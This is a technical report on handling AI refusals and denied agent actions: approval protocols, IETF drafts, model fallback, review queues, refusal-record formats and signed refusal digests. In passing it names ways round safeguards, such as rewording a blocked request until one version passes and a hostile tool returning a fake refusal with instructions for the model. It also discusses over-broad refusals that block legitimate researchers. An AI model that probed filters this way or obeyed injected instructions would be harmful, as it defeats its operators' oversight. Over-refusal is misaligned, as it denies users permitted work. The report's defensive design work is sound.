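| Airline, all | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, where FORGE denied at least one call | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Retail, all | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, where FORGE denied at least one call | 74.0% | 82.3% |

The gains are concentrated where the engine intervened, which is good evidence that the denials helped. But the study didn't test denials without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. Blocking alone could raise the score, because the airline tasks are graded largely on the final state of the database, and an agent may pass just because the engine blocked a wrongful cancellation.

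The wording of a suggestion has to depend on whether software or a person grants the approval. In another test, agents had to register before they could search a US database of drug labels. After a denial, FORGE sent a message instructing them to call the registration tool repeatedly until it approved them. The agents recovered in all 15 trials and answered every question correctly. But if approval had to come from a person, such as the engineer's manager, the same message could lead an agent to send that person several hundred identical requests.

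### Recoverable denials

A *recoverable denial* is one that somebody can lift by meeting a stated condition. The condition may be a step the agent can take, such as running a scanner, or a decision that only a person can make.

In LeanGuard's DTap test, the agents could read records but had no authority to change them, and nobody could grant it. Their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In 810 of the 1,918 runs that succeeded only without the guard, the first obstacle was a change that nobody had authorized. Most of the others failed because the guard blocked patient registration in the medical tasks.

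An approval also needs a clear scope. Under Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules, a customer's confirmation can come from anywhere in the conversation and isn't tied to a particular reservation. In LeanGuard, each confirmation covers one action with its exact details, and the agent can use that confirmation only once. Under the looser rule, a "yes" to running the sample on an isolated machine might also cover running it on a colleague's laptop.

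### The AuthZEN access request profile

AuthZEN is a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. AuthZEN's Authorization API is a common way for software to check with a policy engine whether an action is allowed. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) extends the API with a *requestable denial*, which means the action is denied for now but the caller can request approval.

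For the engineer's sample, the process would work like this:

1. The gateway that controls her agent's tools asks the policy engine whether the agent may run the sample.
2. The engine answers no and adds an `access_request` object.
3. The gateway sends a request to an approval service and identifies the original denial.
4. The service returns a *task handle*, an identifier that the gateway can use to check progress.
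5. A manager approves the request.
6. The gateway asks the policy engine again, and the tool runs only if the engine now says yes.

The engine's answer in step 2 might contain:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-5521",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "run_malware_sample",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-07T15:10:00Z"
    }
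  }
}
```

An `access_request` object in the denial means that the gateway can request access. Without it, the gateway must treat the denial as not appealable through this route, whatever the reason field contains. The `template` value directs the request to the right approval process, and `evaluation_id` ties it to this denial, so nobody can attach the approval to a different action. The gateway has until `expires_at` to submit the request.

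Step 6 prevents old approvals from becoming permanent permissions. McGuinness describes the usual alternative, in which somebody clicks "approve" in a chat channel, an administrator widens a list of allowed actions, and nobody looks at the exception again. Under the profile, an approval is only one input to a new decision. The engine can still deny the run if the test machine has rejoined the office network since the manager approved it.

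The profile covers missing authority but not missing information. If the agent's request doesn't specify which machine to use, the agent should add the name and ask again, without involving the manager. If the approval form requires information the agent doesn't have, such as a business justification, the software must not make up an answer. It has to pass the form to somebody who can complete it or treat the denial as final.

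Approval may take days, so the task handle has to remain valid after a restart. The agent could work on the rest of its report, shut down overnight and let another process continue from the same handle. The request can also include a key that identifies repeated submissions, so retrying it doesn't create a second task for the manager.

The working group adopted the proposal in May 2026, and Draft 1 followed in June. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the proposal, but its details can still change. McGuinness's own explanation of the proposal uses the field names `expires_in` and `request_context`, while Draft 1 uses `expires_at` and `binding_token`, so software written from the explanation would not match the draft.

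### Two individual Internet-Drafts

Two individual Internet-Drafts from 2026 deal with denied agent actions. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and an individual draft is a personal proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. It is not a standard. It expires within six months unless the author renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress.

*An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) covers cases in which proof of authorization is missing, out of date or impossible to verify. The service refuses the action and returns a *challenge*, a list of the evidence it still needs. Over HTTP, the response is a 403 with a Problem Details body. For the engineer's sample, the challenge might require a manager's approval receipt no more than five minutes old and suggest where to get one.

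The challenge includes a digital fingerprint of the exact action, so evidence for one machine won't work for another. The agent must satisfy every item on the list and can use each challenge only once. If it returns with the wrong receipt, it needs a new challenge. The service can also set an earliest retry time with a random delay, so that refused agents don't all retry at once.

Satisfying a challenge doesn't guarantee permission, because the service still applies its current policy. A refusal may also suggest an address for obtaining evidence. Schrock requires the agent's own policy to approve that address before the agent sends credentials there, because an attacker could otherwise use a refusal to steal them.

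Schrock published a version of the draft in July 2026 and had reached revision 07 by August 10. That revision expires on February 11, 2027. Schrock submitted it as an independent, informational document, so formal publication wouldn't make it an IETF standard. *Txn Challenge* (2026), a related individual draft, uses the OAuth authorization system. The refused program takes a challenge to a separate server, which obtains any needed approval and issues a token for that one operation.

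Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, proposes a shared vocabulary for the policy engine's answer. The engine returns one of six verdicts:

- `permit` lets the action proceed.
- `deny` stops it.
- `propose` means that a person must approve it first.
- `dry_run` allows a rehearsal with no real effect.
- `observe` allows a read that changes nothing.
- `replay` means that the engine has already decided this request.

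Each verdict comes with exactly one of twelve reason codes, or with a vendor's own code prefixed with "x-". Some codes point to a next step. If the engineer's team has used up its daily upload limit, the engine returns `budget_exhausted` or `rate_exhausted`. It should also give the limit, the amount left and the time window, so the agent can work out whether waiting will help. The code `tier_confirm` means policy requires a person's approval, and `no_compensating_command` means nobody can undo the action, so the agent may not take it alone.

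AADP's codes only partly match LeanGuard's classes. An invalid call might return `malformed`, or `default_deny` if no policy covers that kind of action. But AADP has no standard code for a missing earlier step or for an order that belongs to another customer. A company would need vendor codes for these, which other companies' software wouldn't recognize. Each verdict can also include only one reason, so if an upload broke three rules, the verdict would list only one of them.

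Under Saha's rules, the engine must check an action's details before it asks a person to approve it, so a manager never reviews a request that policy would block anyway. Each approval works once. If an administrator activates the emergency stop after the manager approves an action, the engine must still deny the action. If the engine can't reach its own records, it should not report an ordinary denial, because an operator could mistake a broken database for a policy decision.

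AADP returns HTTP 200 for a denial, while Schrock's draft uses 403. The choices are compatible because they apply to different requests. In AADP, the gateway requests a decision on whether an action is allowed, so a denial is a successful response. Schrock's challenge is sent when an agent asks a service to perform the action and the service refuses.

Saha's September 2026 version expires on March 5, 2027. Its header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, which is Saha's goal, not a decision by the IETF.

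### Who can lift each denial

The class of a denial narrows down who can fix it. The table applies LeanGuard's five classes to the engineer's work.

| Class | The agent can fix it alone | A person has to act | The attempt should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | It left out the machine's name | It needs a tool that nobody has given it | No available tool can do the job |
| State incompatibility | The machine is off, and the agent may start it | Somebody must unplug the machine from the office network | Another team has deleted the sample |
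| Temporal incompatibility | It must save a clean copy of the disk first | The missing step is a colleague's review | It has already made the one run that policy allows |
| Authorization failure | It chose another team's machine by mistake | The manager hasn't approved the run | The manager refused |
| Policy prohibition | Only one detail breaks the rule, such as the choice of network | Only a change to the policy itself would help | Policy bans running this type of malware |

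By default, an agent should try to resolve a denial itself if the reason is invalidity or timing, ask a person if it is an authorization failure, and stop if it is a prohibition. State incompatibility has no good default because some states change and others don't.

Sankar and colleagues also sorted the 1,613 policy denials on τ²-bench by the fix each one needed.

| Fix | Denials | Who can supply it |
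|---|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 | The agent |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | The agent, sometimes with the customer's help |
| Different details in the call | 252 | Usually the agent |
| The customer's approval | 185 | A person |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 | Nobody |
| None, because policy doesn't allow it | 153 | Nobody |

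The agents could therefore have corrected about two-thirds of the denied calls without anyone's approval, and about a fifth of the denials should have ended the attempt. The agents' recovery rate was much lower than two-thirds, at 9.1%, although it counts only actions they later carried out, not switches to a different tool.

Software can sometimes find the correction itself. For the 252 denials that needed different details, the researchers had Lean search for a small change that the policy would accept. Lean found such a change, with a proof, for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never received these corrections, and it is unknown how the corrections would have affected task completion.

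The class alone isn't enough to choose the next step. In 194 of the same 252 denials, the failed rule belonged to the policy prohibition class, which has only 313 denials in total. For example, the shop's policy prohibited certain refunds because the agent had chosen the wrong payment method. In 64 of 65 such cases, the search found that a refund to an allowed method would satisfy the policy. A program that stopped at every "policy prohibition" would have abandoned those refunds, so the engine should report the possible fix in a separate field.

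## Choosing the next step: retry, change model, ask for approval or send to a reviewer

After a refusal, software has six possible next steps. Each depends on a different fact about the refusal.

| Next step | When it makes sense | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Resend the same request | A fault stopped it | Whether a guard layer made a decision at all |
| Change the request | One passage or instruction caused the refusal | Which part caused it |
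| Switch to another model | The policy lets a different model answer | The policy area and the permitted models |
| Get approval or verified access | Somebody can grant permission | Who can grant it, and for what |
| Send it to a reviewer | It may be a mistake or a sign of misuse | How often this category is wrong, and the user's history |
| Stop | Nobody can lift the refusal | Whether the decision is final |

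Resending an unchanged request is easy to automate, but it's usually the wrong step after a guard has stopped the request. It sometimes works, as it did after OpenAI's check interrupted the coding agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested. But a customer can lose access for repeatedly sending suspicious traffic, so an agent shouldn't keep resending the request.

If the agent changes the request, OpenAI advises narrowing it to a defensive purpose and leaving out exploit details that the purpose doesn't require. The engineer could ask how to detect and remove the program's startup entry instead of how the program creates it. OpenAI says rewording a request doesn't change whether its policy allows it. An agent that keeps rewording a question until one version passes is behaving like an attacker, so a sensible limit is one narrower attempt, logged next to the original.

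According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and memory. The malware itself may have triggered them, and if so, rewording her question won't help.

### Anthropic's fallback

*Fallback* means sending a refused request to a different model that may be allowed to answer it. Anthropic's API does this automatically if the developer sets `fallbacks` to "default". The classifier reports a category, and the API sends the same request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category, then returns a single response to the developer.

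The table shows the routes that Anthropic describes for its apps on that page and in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a similar page about its Opus models. Anthropic doesn't publish the API's default routes for each model, so those may differ from the ones in the table.

| Subject | From Fable 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
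| Developing frontier AI models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | None |

Anthropic sets these routes according to how capable each model is. A less capable model's answer to the same question can do less harm, so Anthropic may block Fable 5.2 from explaining how the engineer's sample survives a restart but let Opus 4.8 explain it. Switching models in this case follows the policy.

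A "reasoning_extraction" refusal has no recommended fallback, so the API returns the refusal. If the engineer's company told her agent to log all of Claude's reasoning, a developer has to change that instruction. According to Anthropic, the developer can still use the new instruction to ask Claude for a brief explanation of its answer, supporting evidence or a list of what it did.

Only a classifier refusal triggers fallback. If Fable 5.2 is overloaded, the API returns an overload error without trying another model. Fallback also doesn't run when Claude itself declines in ordinary text, because the API treats the reply as a finished answer.

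If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. Waiting can help, and the `recommended_model` field names the model to call directly. A company that allows too little traffic on its fallback model could see refusals rise at busy times, even if the classifier and users' questions stay the same.

After a fallback, later turns in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again, but Opus 4.8 might also handle the engineer's next request, even if she only wants the report reformatted. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so her software must allow for the first model trying again at any time.

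Software should normally discard text that arrived before a refusal, but not when automatic fallback happens on a stream. In that case, the second model continues from the partial text, so one model may write the first half of the malware report and another the rest. Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

The replacement answer may be worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so fallback may not explain the whole gap. Still, the engineer should be able to see which model wrote each part of her report.

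Developers also have to set up fallback on every route a request can take. The setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes, and batches don't support automatic fallback. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, then setting an alert on the difference between the two counts. A growing difference means more refusals are leaving users without an answer.

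### What the billing rule implies about each category

When a classifier refuses a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", but not if it is "cyber", "general_harms" or null. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the category.

Anthropic charges for early refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Somebody who sends 100,000 versions of a question about a pathogen pays for each one. Honest customers would also pay when the classifier wrongly flags their requests, which is presumably why Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false positives.

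The rule suggests that a "bio" refusal is more likely to be correct than a "cyber" refusal, but Anthropic gives no figures to show by how much. Its developer guide refers to low *volumes* of false positives, while its help pages refer to the lowest *rates*. Suppose one category has 1,000 refusals, 200 of them mistaken, and another has 100,000 refusals, 5,000 of them mistaken. The first has fewer false positives, but its false positive rate is four times as high (20% compared with 5%).

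Many legitimate researchers can be blocked even when the number of false positives is low. Anthropic describes its Fable safeguards as intentionally broad and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology research. If the policy covers a chemist's question about drug design, Anthropic may count the block as correct.

A category's reliability can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If most of the removed fallbacks were mistakes, a "bio" refusal from July is weaker evidence of misuse than one from October. A company can use the billing list as a rough ranking,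 but people need to label a sample of its own refusals to find out how often those in each category are mistaken.

### Handling a refused reply inside an agent

A refused reply can contain tool calls as well as text. Suppose Claude's reply includes one call to read the sample and another to run it, and the engineer's agent starts the first while Claude is still writing. When a classifier stops the reply, the agent has already read the sample but hasn't started running it.

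Joshi wrote three rules for this situation and tested them on Crewroom.

| Rule | Result in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| Never show a refused reply as an answer, and run none of its unstarted tool calls | Passed |
| Name the true reason for the refusal and whose rule it was | Failed on one route |
| Tell the model which calls did run | Passed |

The second rule failed because of the mistaken empty-reply notice described earlier. Under Joshi's scoring, a run that breaks any rule on a subject fails that whole subject, so Crewroom failed on refusals overall. The two passes are modest evidence because Joshi built the program, wrote the rules and scored the results, and the tests used a scripted stand-in for the AI provider instead of real refusals.

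Joshi also warns of software that links to one vendor's policy when a different vendor refused the request. A provider can also withhold the reason. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development from users, then apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. Before that change, customers' software couldn't have named the rule because it never received that information.

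After a safety refusal, Crewroom asks the model once to continue without the refused part. After a content filter, it asks up to five times, waiting longer each time. Asking once without the refused part is reasonable, but asking five times is harder to justify with a provider that suspends customers for suspicious traffic. Joshi also ends the agent's turn after several refusals, but chose the limit without evidence and leaves the right number open.

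When an action needs a person's approval, the agent shouldn't write the whole request itself, because it could describe a dangerous command in calm language. Crewroom therefore shows its own warning before the agent's explanation. Crewroom never answers an approval request automatically. If nobody is available, as in an overnight run, it refuses the action immediately and gives that as the reason.

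### How many refusals people can review

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests a month, and 0.1% of them (1,000) are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

```
true alarms  = 1,000 × 0.95        = 950
false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01      = 9,990
precision    = 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%
```

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. The filter misjudges only a small share of requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so most flags are false alarms. At two minutes each, reading all 10,940 flags would take about 365 hours, more than two full-time reviewers work in a month.

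Now suppose the filter also reports a category, and the company finds that one category is far more reliable than the other.

| Category | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 10 | 95% | 7 hours |
| B | 760 | 9,980 | 7% | 358 hours |

A reviewer should read every category A flag before any others. This takes about one working day, and nearly every flag is a real problem. The company might also pause the flagged action until the reviewer decides.

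In category B, 93% of the flagged requests are harmless, so the company should give users flagged in this category a quick way to continue, such as a permitted fallback model or a route to verified access. It shouldn't treat a single flag as evidence against anyone. But it can't ignore category B, which contains four-fifths of the harmful requests that the filter caught.

An automated second check can make category B manageable. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 684 true and 499 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 58%, and reading the remaining alarms takes about 39 hours. The check also drops 76 harmful requests from the queue, although the filter can still block them. Reading a random 500 of the 9,557 dropped flags would turn up about four harmful requests, enough for a rough estimate of the loss. A real second check may do worse, because different classifiers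 often make mistakes on the same text.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a real queue with this problem. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used AI judges to find faulty answers for analysts to review. When a second model rechecked 140,000 reported failures from six months of use, it failed to confirm 94% of them.

The researchers tuned 21 of the judges separately. They narrowed many of the instructions to cover only clear failures, chose a model for each judge, and often required several runs to agree before a judge could raise a flag. They then compared the old and new versions on 2,482 invented cases.

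| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The new versions also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set. The researchers had made these failures obvious on purpose, so the judges might still miss subtler ones. Only one of the 21 judges checked for unnecessary refusals, and the study didn't measure how quickly analysts worked. The lesson most likely to apply elsewhere is to tune each category separately, because the best settings differed from judge to judge.

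A queue can also grow because the measuring tool changed. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the answers were no worse. If a company's "cyber" refusals suddenly triple, it should check for a new classifier version before investigating its staff.

When a prompt is uncertain, software can also let the model answer and then check the answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested this with a guard called Jev, and only 79 of 970 requests (8.1%) needed the second check. This check could let through answers to harmless questions, such as "What is suicide?", that a prompt filter would block. However, only 7 of the 13 answers that the second check alone blocked were harmful. Thirteen answers are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result suggests that people should also review some of the second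 check's blocks.

### Whether labels help reviewers

No study seems to have measured whether refusal categories help people review AI refusals faster or more accurately. The closest evidence comes from social media moderation and network security.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a description of the rule the post might have broken, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and labeled, for example with one phrase marked as the target and another as a dehumanizing comparison.

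The rule description had no measurable effect on speed. In a survey afterward, 80% of the moderators said they looked at the rule descriptions only when in doubt. The highlighted words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, without significantly changing accuracy. However, people had prepared the highlights, and only 10% of the posts came with deliberately wrong explanations. The best model available at the time was much less accurate, so automatic highlights might save less time or none.

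By analogy, the label "cyber" can send a refusal to the right reviewer but probably won't help an experienced one read it faster. Seeing the passage that triggered the classifier might help with that. Anthropic's refusal signal doesn't identify the passage, but a company can record it when its own classifiers are triggered.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) found larger gains with a tool that suggests which details of a network security alert to examine. Participants who received one set of suggestions classified 86.5% of alerts correctly and took 142 seconds per alert on average, compared with 65.4% and 187 seconds without help. The biggest improvement was in recognizing false alarms, which is the skill a reviewer of category B needs most. Participants recognized none of them without help and 53.8% with those suggestions.

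The results imply that only about 13 people took part, and individual times varied widely. A version of the tool that gave repeated suggestions didn't improve accuracy, though participants used it last, which may have affected the result. Together, the two studies suggest that specific evidence helps reviewers more than a category name does, but neither tested prompts or refusals.

### Repeated refusals from one user

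Repeated violations are one of the reasons Anthropic gives for banning an account, but a refusal isn't always a violation. False positives often come in groups, so three refusals in a day may not mean that a user is testing the limits.

Suppose two honest users each send 20 requests a day. Each request has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged if it comes from a marketing employee and a 30% chance if it comes from a malware analyst. If the flags are independent, the employee has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more in a day, while the analyst has a 96% chance. A rule that refers users to a reviewer after three flags in a day would therefore refer the analyst almost every day.

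Flags in one conversation aren't independent either, because a refused question may stay in the history and trigger the classifier again on later turns. A company should therefore group refusals that share a cause and compare each user with people who do similar work. The engineer's ten "cyber" refusals about one sample should become one item in the queue. Three refusals in category A from separate conversations are a better reason for a prompt review.

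### Appeals and verified access

A user who thinks a single refusal was a mistake can usually send feedback or contact support, while banned users can file an appeal. According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, or about 4%.

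Neither percentage is an error rate for bans, because most banned users don't appeal and those who do may have stronger cases. The percentages also don't measure mistaken refusals. To find its own rate of mistaken refusals, a company should have people review a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody disputed.

Verified access is a more lasting solution for the engineer than disputing each block. Her organization applies once, and Anthropic aims to decide or ask for more information within seven business days. If Anthropic approves the application, the organization's administrator chooses who receives access. Approved users should expect fewer blocks but no less oversight, because the program requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access.

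If Claude still blocks her after approval, Anthropic suggests checking that the administrator gave her access, that she is in the right workspace and that her tier covers the task. Approval covers security work on her organization's own code, products and infrastructure. If she analyzes malware for a customer, her organization needs separate approval for that service.

OpenAI's Daybreak program has more settings to check. An organization owner must turn on access for a specific non-default project, and each API request must select the access tier. With Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less often, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards. An engineer with Blue access could therefore solve the problem by switching from Astra to Sol. Some blocks and model refusals will remain even when every setting is correct.

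### A decision table for the engineer

The table assumes that her agent can recognize each signal. It should record every refusal, even if the next step succeeds.

| What her agent receives | Next step | Who acts | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overload or rate limit error | Wait, then resend | The agent | Logging it as a refusal |
| "cyber" from Fable 5.2 | Use the recommended fallback and label the answer with the model's name | The agent | Resending to Fable 5.2 |
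| "cyber" from the fallback model too | Narrow the request once, then check or apply for verified access | The engineer and an administrator | Rewording until something passes |
| A refusal that includes `recommended_model` | Call that model directly, after a short wait if it is busy | The agent | Assuming that the fallback model refused |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Remove the instruction that asks for reasoning | A developer | Switching models |
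| "cyber_policy" from OpenAI | Stop sending, check the access settings, then contact support with the request ID | An administrator | Sending test requests in a loop |
| A polite refusal written by the model | Check any claim that it can't do the task, then narrow the request once | The agent, then the engineer | Saving the refusal as the analysis |
| A tool call that needs the manager's approval | Request approval and work on another part of the report | The manager | Reusing an approval for a different machine |
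| A tool call that policy forbids in any form | Stop that step and list it as unfinished | The agent | Trying the same action with a different command |
| Several "cyber" refusals about one sample | Create one review item that links them all | A reviewer at her company | Treating the number of refusals as proof of misuse |

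## A shared refusal record: fields, audiences, versions and tests

The engineer's agent needs separate code for each vendor because vendors have no common format for refusals. Her company can limit that work by converting each refusal into a *refusal record*, structured data that describes one refusal in the company's own format. Its dashboard, review queue and agent would then have only one format to read.

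### An example record

Suppose the engineer asks how her malware sample survives a restart, and her company's gateway blocks the question because a rule there requires approval for it. The record might look like the example below. Its names and values are invented, and it is not a standard.

```
{
  "record_version": "1.0",
  "record_id": "refusal-20931",
  "trace_id": "trace-7c1e",
  "deciding_layer": "gateway",
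  "intervention_point": "input",
  "scope": "request",
  "policy_area": "cybersecurity",
  "rule": {"owner": "company", "id": "malware-questions",
           "version": "2026-11-03"},
  "severity": {"level": 2, "scale": "company-0-to-3"},
  "confidence": {"score": 0.91, "source": "malware-filter-1.4"},
  "next_step": {"action": "escalate", "to": "security-managers"},
  "original_code": "MALWARE_QUESTION",
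  "inferred": [],
  "unknown": []
}
```

Three of the fields take their values from fixed lists.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Deciding layer (6) | Account check, input classifier, model, output classifier, gateway, policy engine |
| Policy area (12) | Cybersecurity, biology and weapons, violence and other crime, hate and harassment, sexual content, child safety, self-harm, privacy, intellectual property, professional advice, AI development, unclassified |
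| Next step (5) | Retry, change, escalate, review, stop |

"Change" covers a different request or a different model. "Escalate" means asking somebody who can grant permission. "Review" means a person checks whether the refusal was a mistake or a sign of misuse.

The point of intervention (input, output, tool call or tool result) needs its own field because one gateway can check all four. The rule has a version because the company may rewrite it, and a reviewer in December needs to know which wording applied in October. The trace identifier links the record to the trace of the whole session. The last two fields list values the software inferred or couldn't determine. They are empty here because the company's own gateway made the decision and could fill in every value.

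### Separate fields or one list of codes

A company could instead combine the three fixed lists into single codes, such as GATEWAY_CYBERSECURITY_ESCALATE. Covering every combination would take 6 × 12 × 5 = 360 codes, whereas separate fields need only 6 + 12 + 5 = 23 values. Adding a seventh layer would require 60 more combined codes, but only one more value in the separate fields. In practice, the company would need somewhat fewer combined codes, because it could leave out the many combinations that would never occur.

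Mozilla's *Taxonomy* page, which describes guards rather than refusals, separates its fields in this way. It has 9 categories, 3 stages, 6 forms of result and 4 ways to run a guard, so it needs only 22 values instead of a separate label for each of the 648 possible combinations. Saha also separates the verdict on an agent's action from the reason for that verdict. Under Saha's proposed rules, an expert reviewing additions should reject any new verdict that an existing verdict and a reason code can express.

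There is still a good case for a short flat list of codes. A developer can compare one string, set an alert on it and write a help page for it. Separate fields also allow contradictory combinations, such as a suspended organization with "retry" as the next step. Lumyn's *Reason Codes Are A Contract*, a page about software that allows or blocks AI actions, recommends fixed codes, with variable values such as a risk score of 0.87 in another field. It suggests a separate code for anything that would deserve its own alert or chart. By that test, "policy violation" is too broad, and a code for each refund amount is too narrow.

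Lumyn's list shows how codes start to multiply in a flat scheme. It has one code for blocking a request that resembles a past failure and another for escalating such a request, although the finding is the same and a separate field already records the verdict.

The engineer's company could use both separate fields and short codes. It would store the fields and have software derive perhaps ten codes from them for the most common cases, so the two would always match.

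### Translating three vendors' signals

The table translates three signals that the engineer's question might produce. Anthropic's refusal arrives before any output. The Amazon Bedrock response includes a trace showing that the prompt matched a topic her company had forbidden. "Guess" marks a value that the signal suggests but doesn't establish.

| Field | Anthropic: "refusal", "cyber" | OpenAI: "cyber_policy" | Bedrock: "guardrail_intervened", "malware development" |
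|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding layer | **Guess:** input classifier | **Unknown:** account check or classifier | Input classifier, set up by her company |
| Point of intervention | **Guess:** input | **Unknown** | Input |
| Scope | Request | **Unknown:** request, user or organization | Request |
| Policy area | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | **Guess:** cybersecurity |
| Rule and version | Usage policy, clause and version **unknown** | **Unknown** | The forbidden topic, version **unknown** |
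| Severity | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Confidence | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Next step | **Guess:** change the model | **Unknown** until the scope is clear | **Guess:** escalate to the topic's owner |

Her company's software supplies the record and trace identifiers, and it should also save each vendor's original code and request ID.

The company can fill some gaps with what it knows about itself. For example, unless it has zero data retention at OpenAI, its software can enter "account check" as the layer behind "cyber_policy" and list that field as inferred. The colleague who wrote the Bedrock topic can decide once which policy area it belongs to, so that it is no longer a guess.

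The severity and confidence rows should have no default value. A developer might enter "medium" to keep a chart from breaking, and an analyst would later read it as a measurement.

"Unknown" and "unclassified" also need to be separate values. Anthropic's null category translates to "unclassified". OpenAI's "content_filter" translates to "unknown", because the filter may have had a clear category that the response leaves out. A company could reduce the number of unclassified records with a better list of categories, but only OpenAI could reduce the number of unknown ones.

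### Who sees which field

Not everybody who handles a refusal needs the whole record. The table gives one reasonable division.

| Field | End user | Developer | Agent | Reviewer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding layer | In plain words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy area | Broad area | Yes | Broad area | Yes | Yes |
| Rule and version | Link to the published rule | Yes, for the company's own rules | No | Yes | Yes |
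| Severity and confidence | No | For the company's own filters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Next step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record identifier | As a reference number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original prompt | Already has it | Only with permission | Already has it | When needed | A sample, under access controls |

People disagree about how much a refusal should disclose. Precise reasons let honest users correct a request, find the right person to ask and contest a mistake, and they let auditors check whether a company applies its rules as written. But they can also help someone probing the safeguards learn how those safeguards work. The table keeps scores from users and agents because a score returned on every attempt reveals more than a category name, which reveals little.

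Withholding reasons can also weaken security. Many networks block dangerous sites by refusing to look them up in DNS, the system that turns a website's name into a network address. *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (Wing, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who receive no explanation may keep trying, or may switch to a network that filters nothing and lose their protection against malware. Similarly, a developer whose requests fail without explanation could move to a model with weaker safeguards.

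The proposed remedy is a small set of fields for a contact address, a justification in prose, a numeric code for the cause, the organization that filtered the lookup, and the language of the text. Software may display the justification but must not use it in automated decisions about security policy. If a site is blocked for both malware and phishing, the code gives the main cause and the prose lists both. An AI refusal record would be better with the other causes in a list rather than in prose.

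A reference number is a useful compromise between full detail and none. In *DNS Filtering Transparency* (Nottingham and Adrian, 2026), the server returns only the name of a registered database and the identifier of an entry in it. The browser decides which databases to trust and whether to show the user a link. The design omits free text and arbitrary links because a DNS response can come from an untrusted network, whose operator could use either to deceive people. An agent faces a similar risk because a hostile tool could return a "refusal" containing instructions for the model.

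Looking up an entry can reveal the user's network address to the database's operator, along with the fact that the user encountered a block. Nottingham and Adrian therefore forbid applications from opening the link automatically unless they use a proxy or a similar protection. The engineer's agent shouldn't open an outside link after every refusal either.

The prompt is the most sensitive item. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) permits the log to hold only a *hash* of the prompt, a fingerprint computed from the text. This keeps the log from becoming a collection of harmful requests, but someone with a list of likely prompts could hash each one and look for a match. Reviewers would also need a separate, secure store of prompts to judge whether a refusal was a mistake.

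### Signed evidence for outsiders

An auditor must also decide whether to believe the records. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), an Internet-Draft, addresses how to prove that a system for controlling agents refuses what its vendor claims it refuses. The vendor runs a published set of test attacks and issues a *refusal digest*, a signed file that describes each attack, the exact error message the system returned, and every event the system logged during the attempt.

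The proof is the absence of a particular event from the log. Suppose one test tries to run a malware sample after the manager's approval has expired. The digest lists the event that a successful attack would have caused, perhaps `sample_started`. The log should show the expired approval but not that event.

Anyone with the vendor's public key can check the digest without access to the system:

1. Confirm that the file has the required structure, including an error message for each refused attack.
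2. Verify the signature on the whole file.
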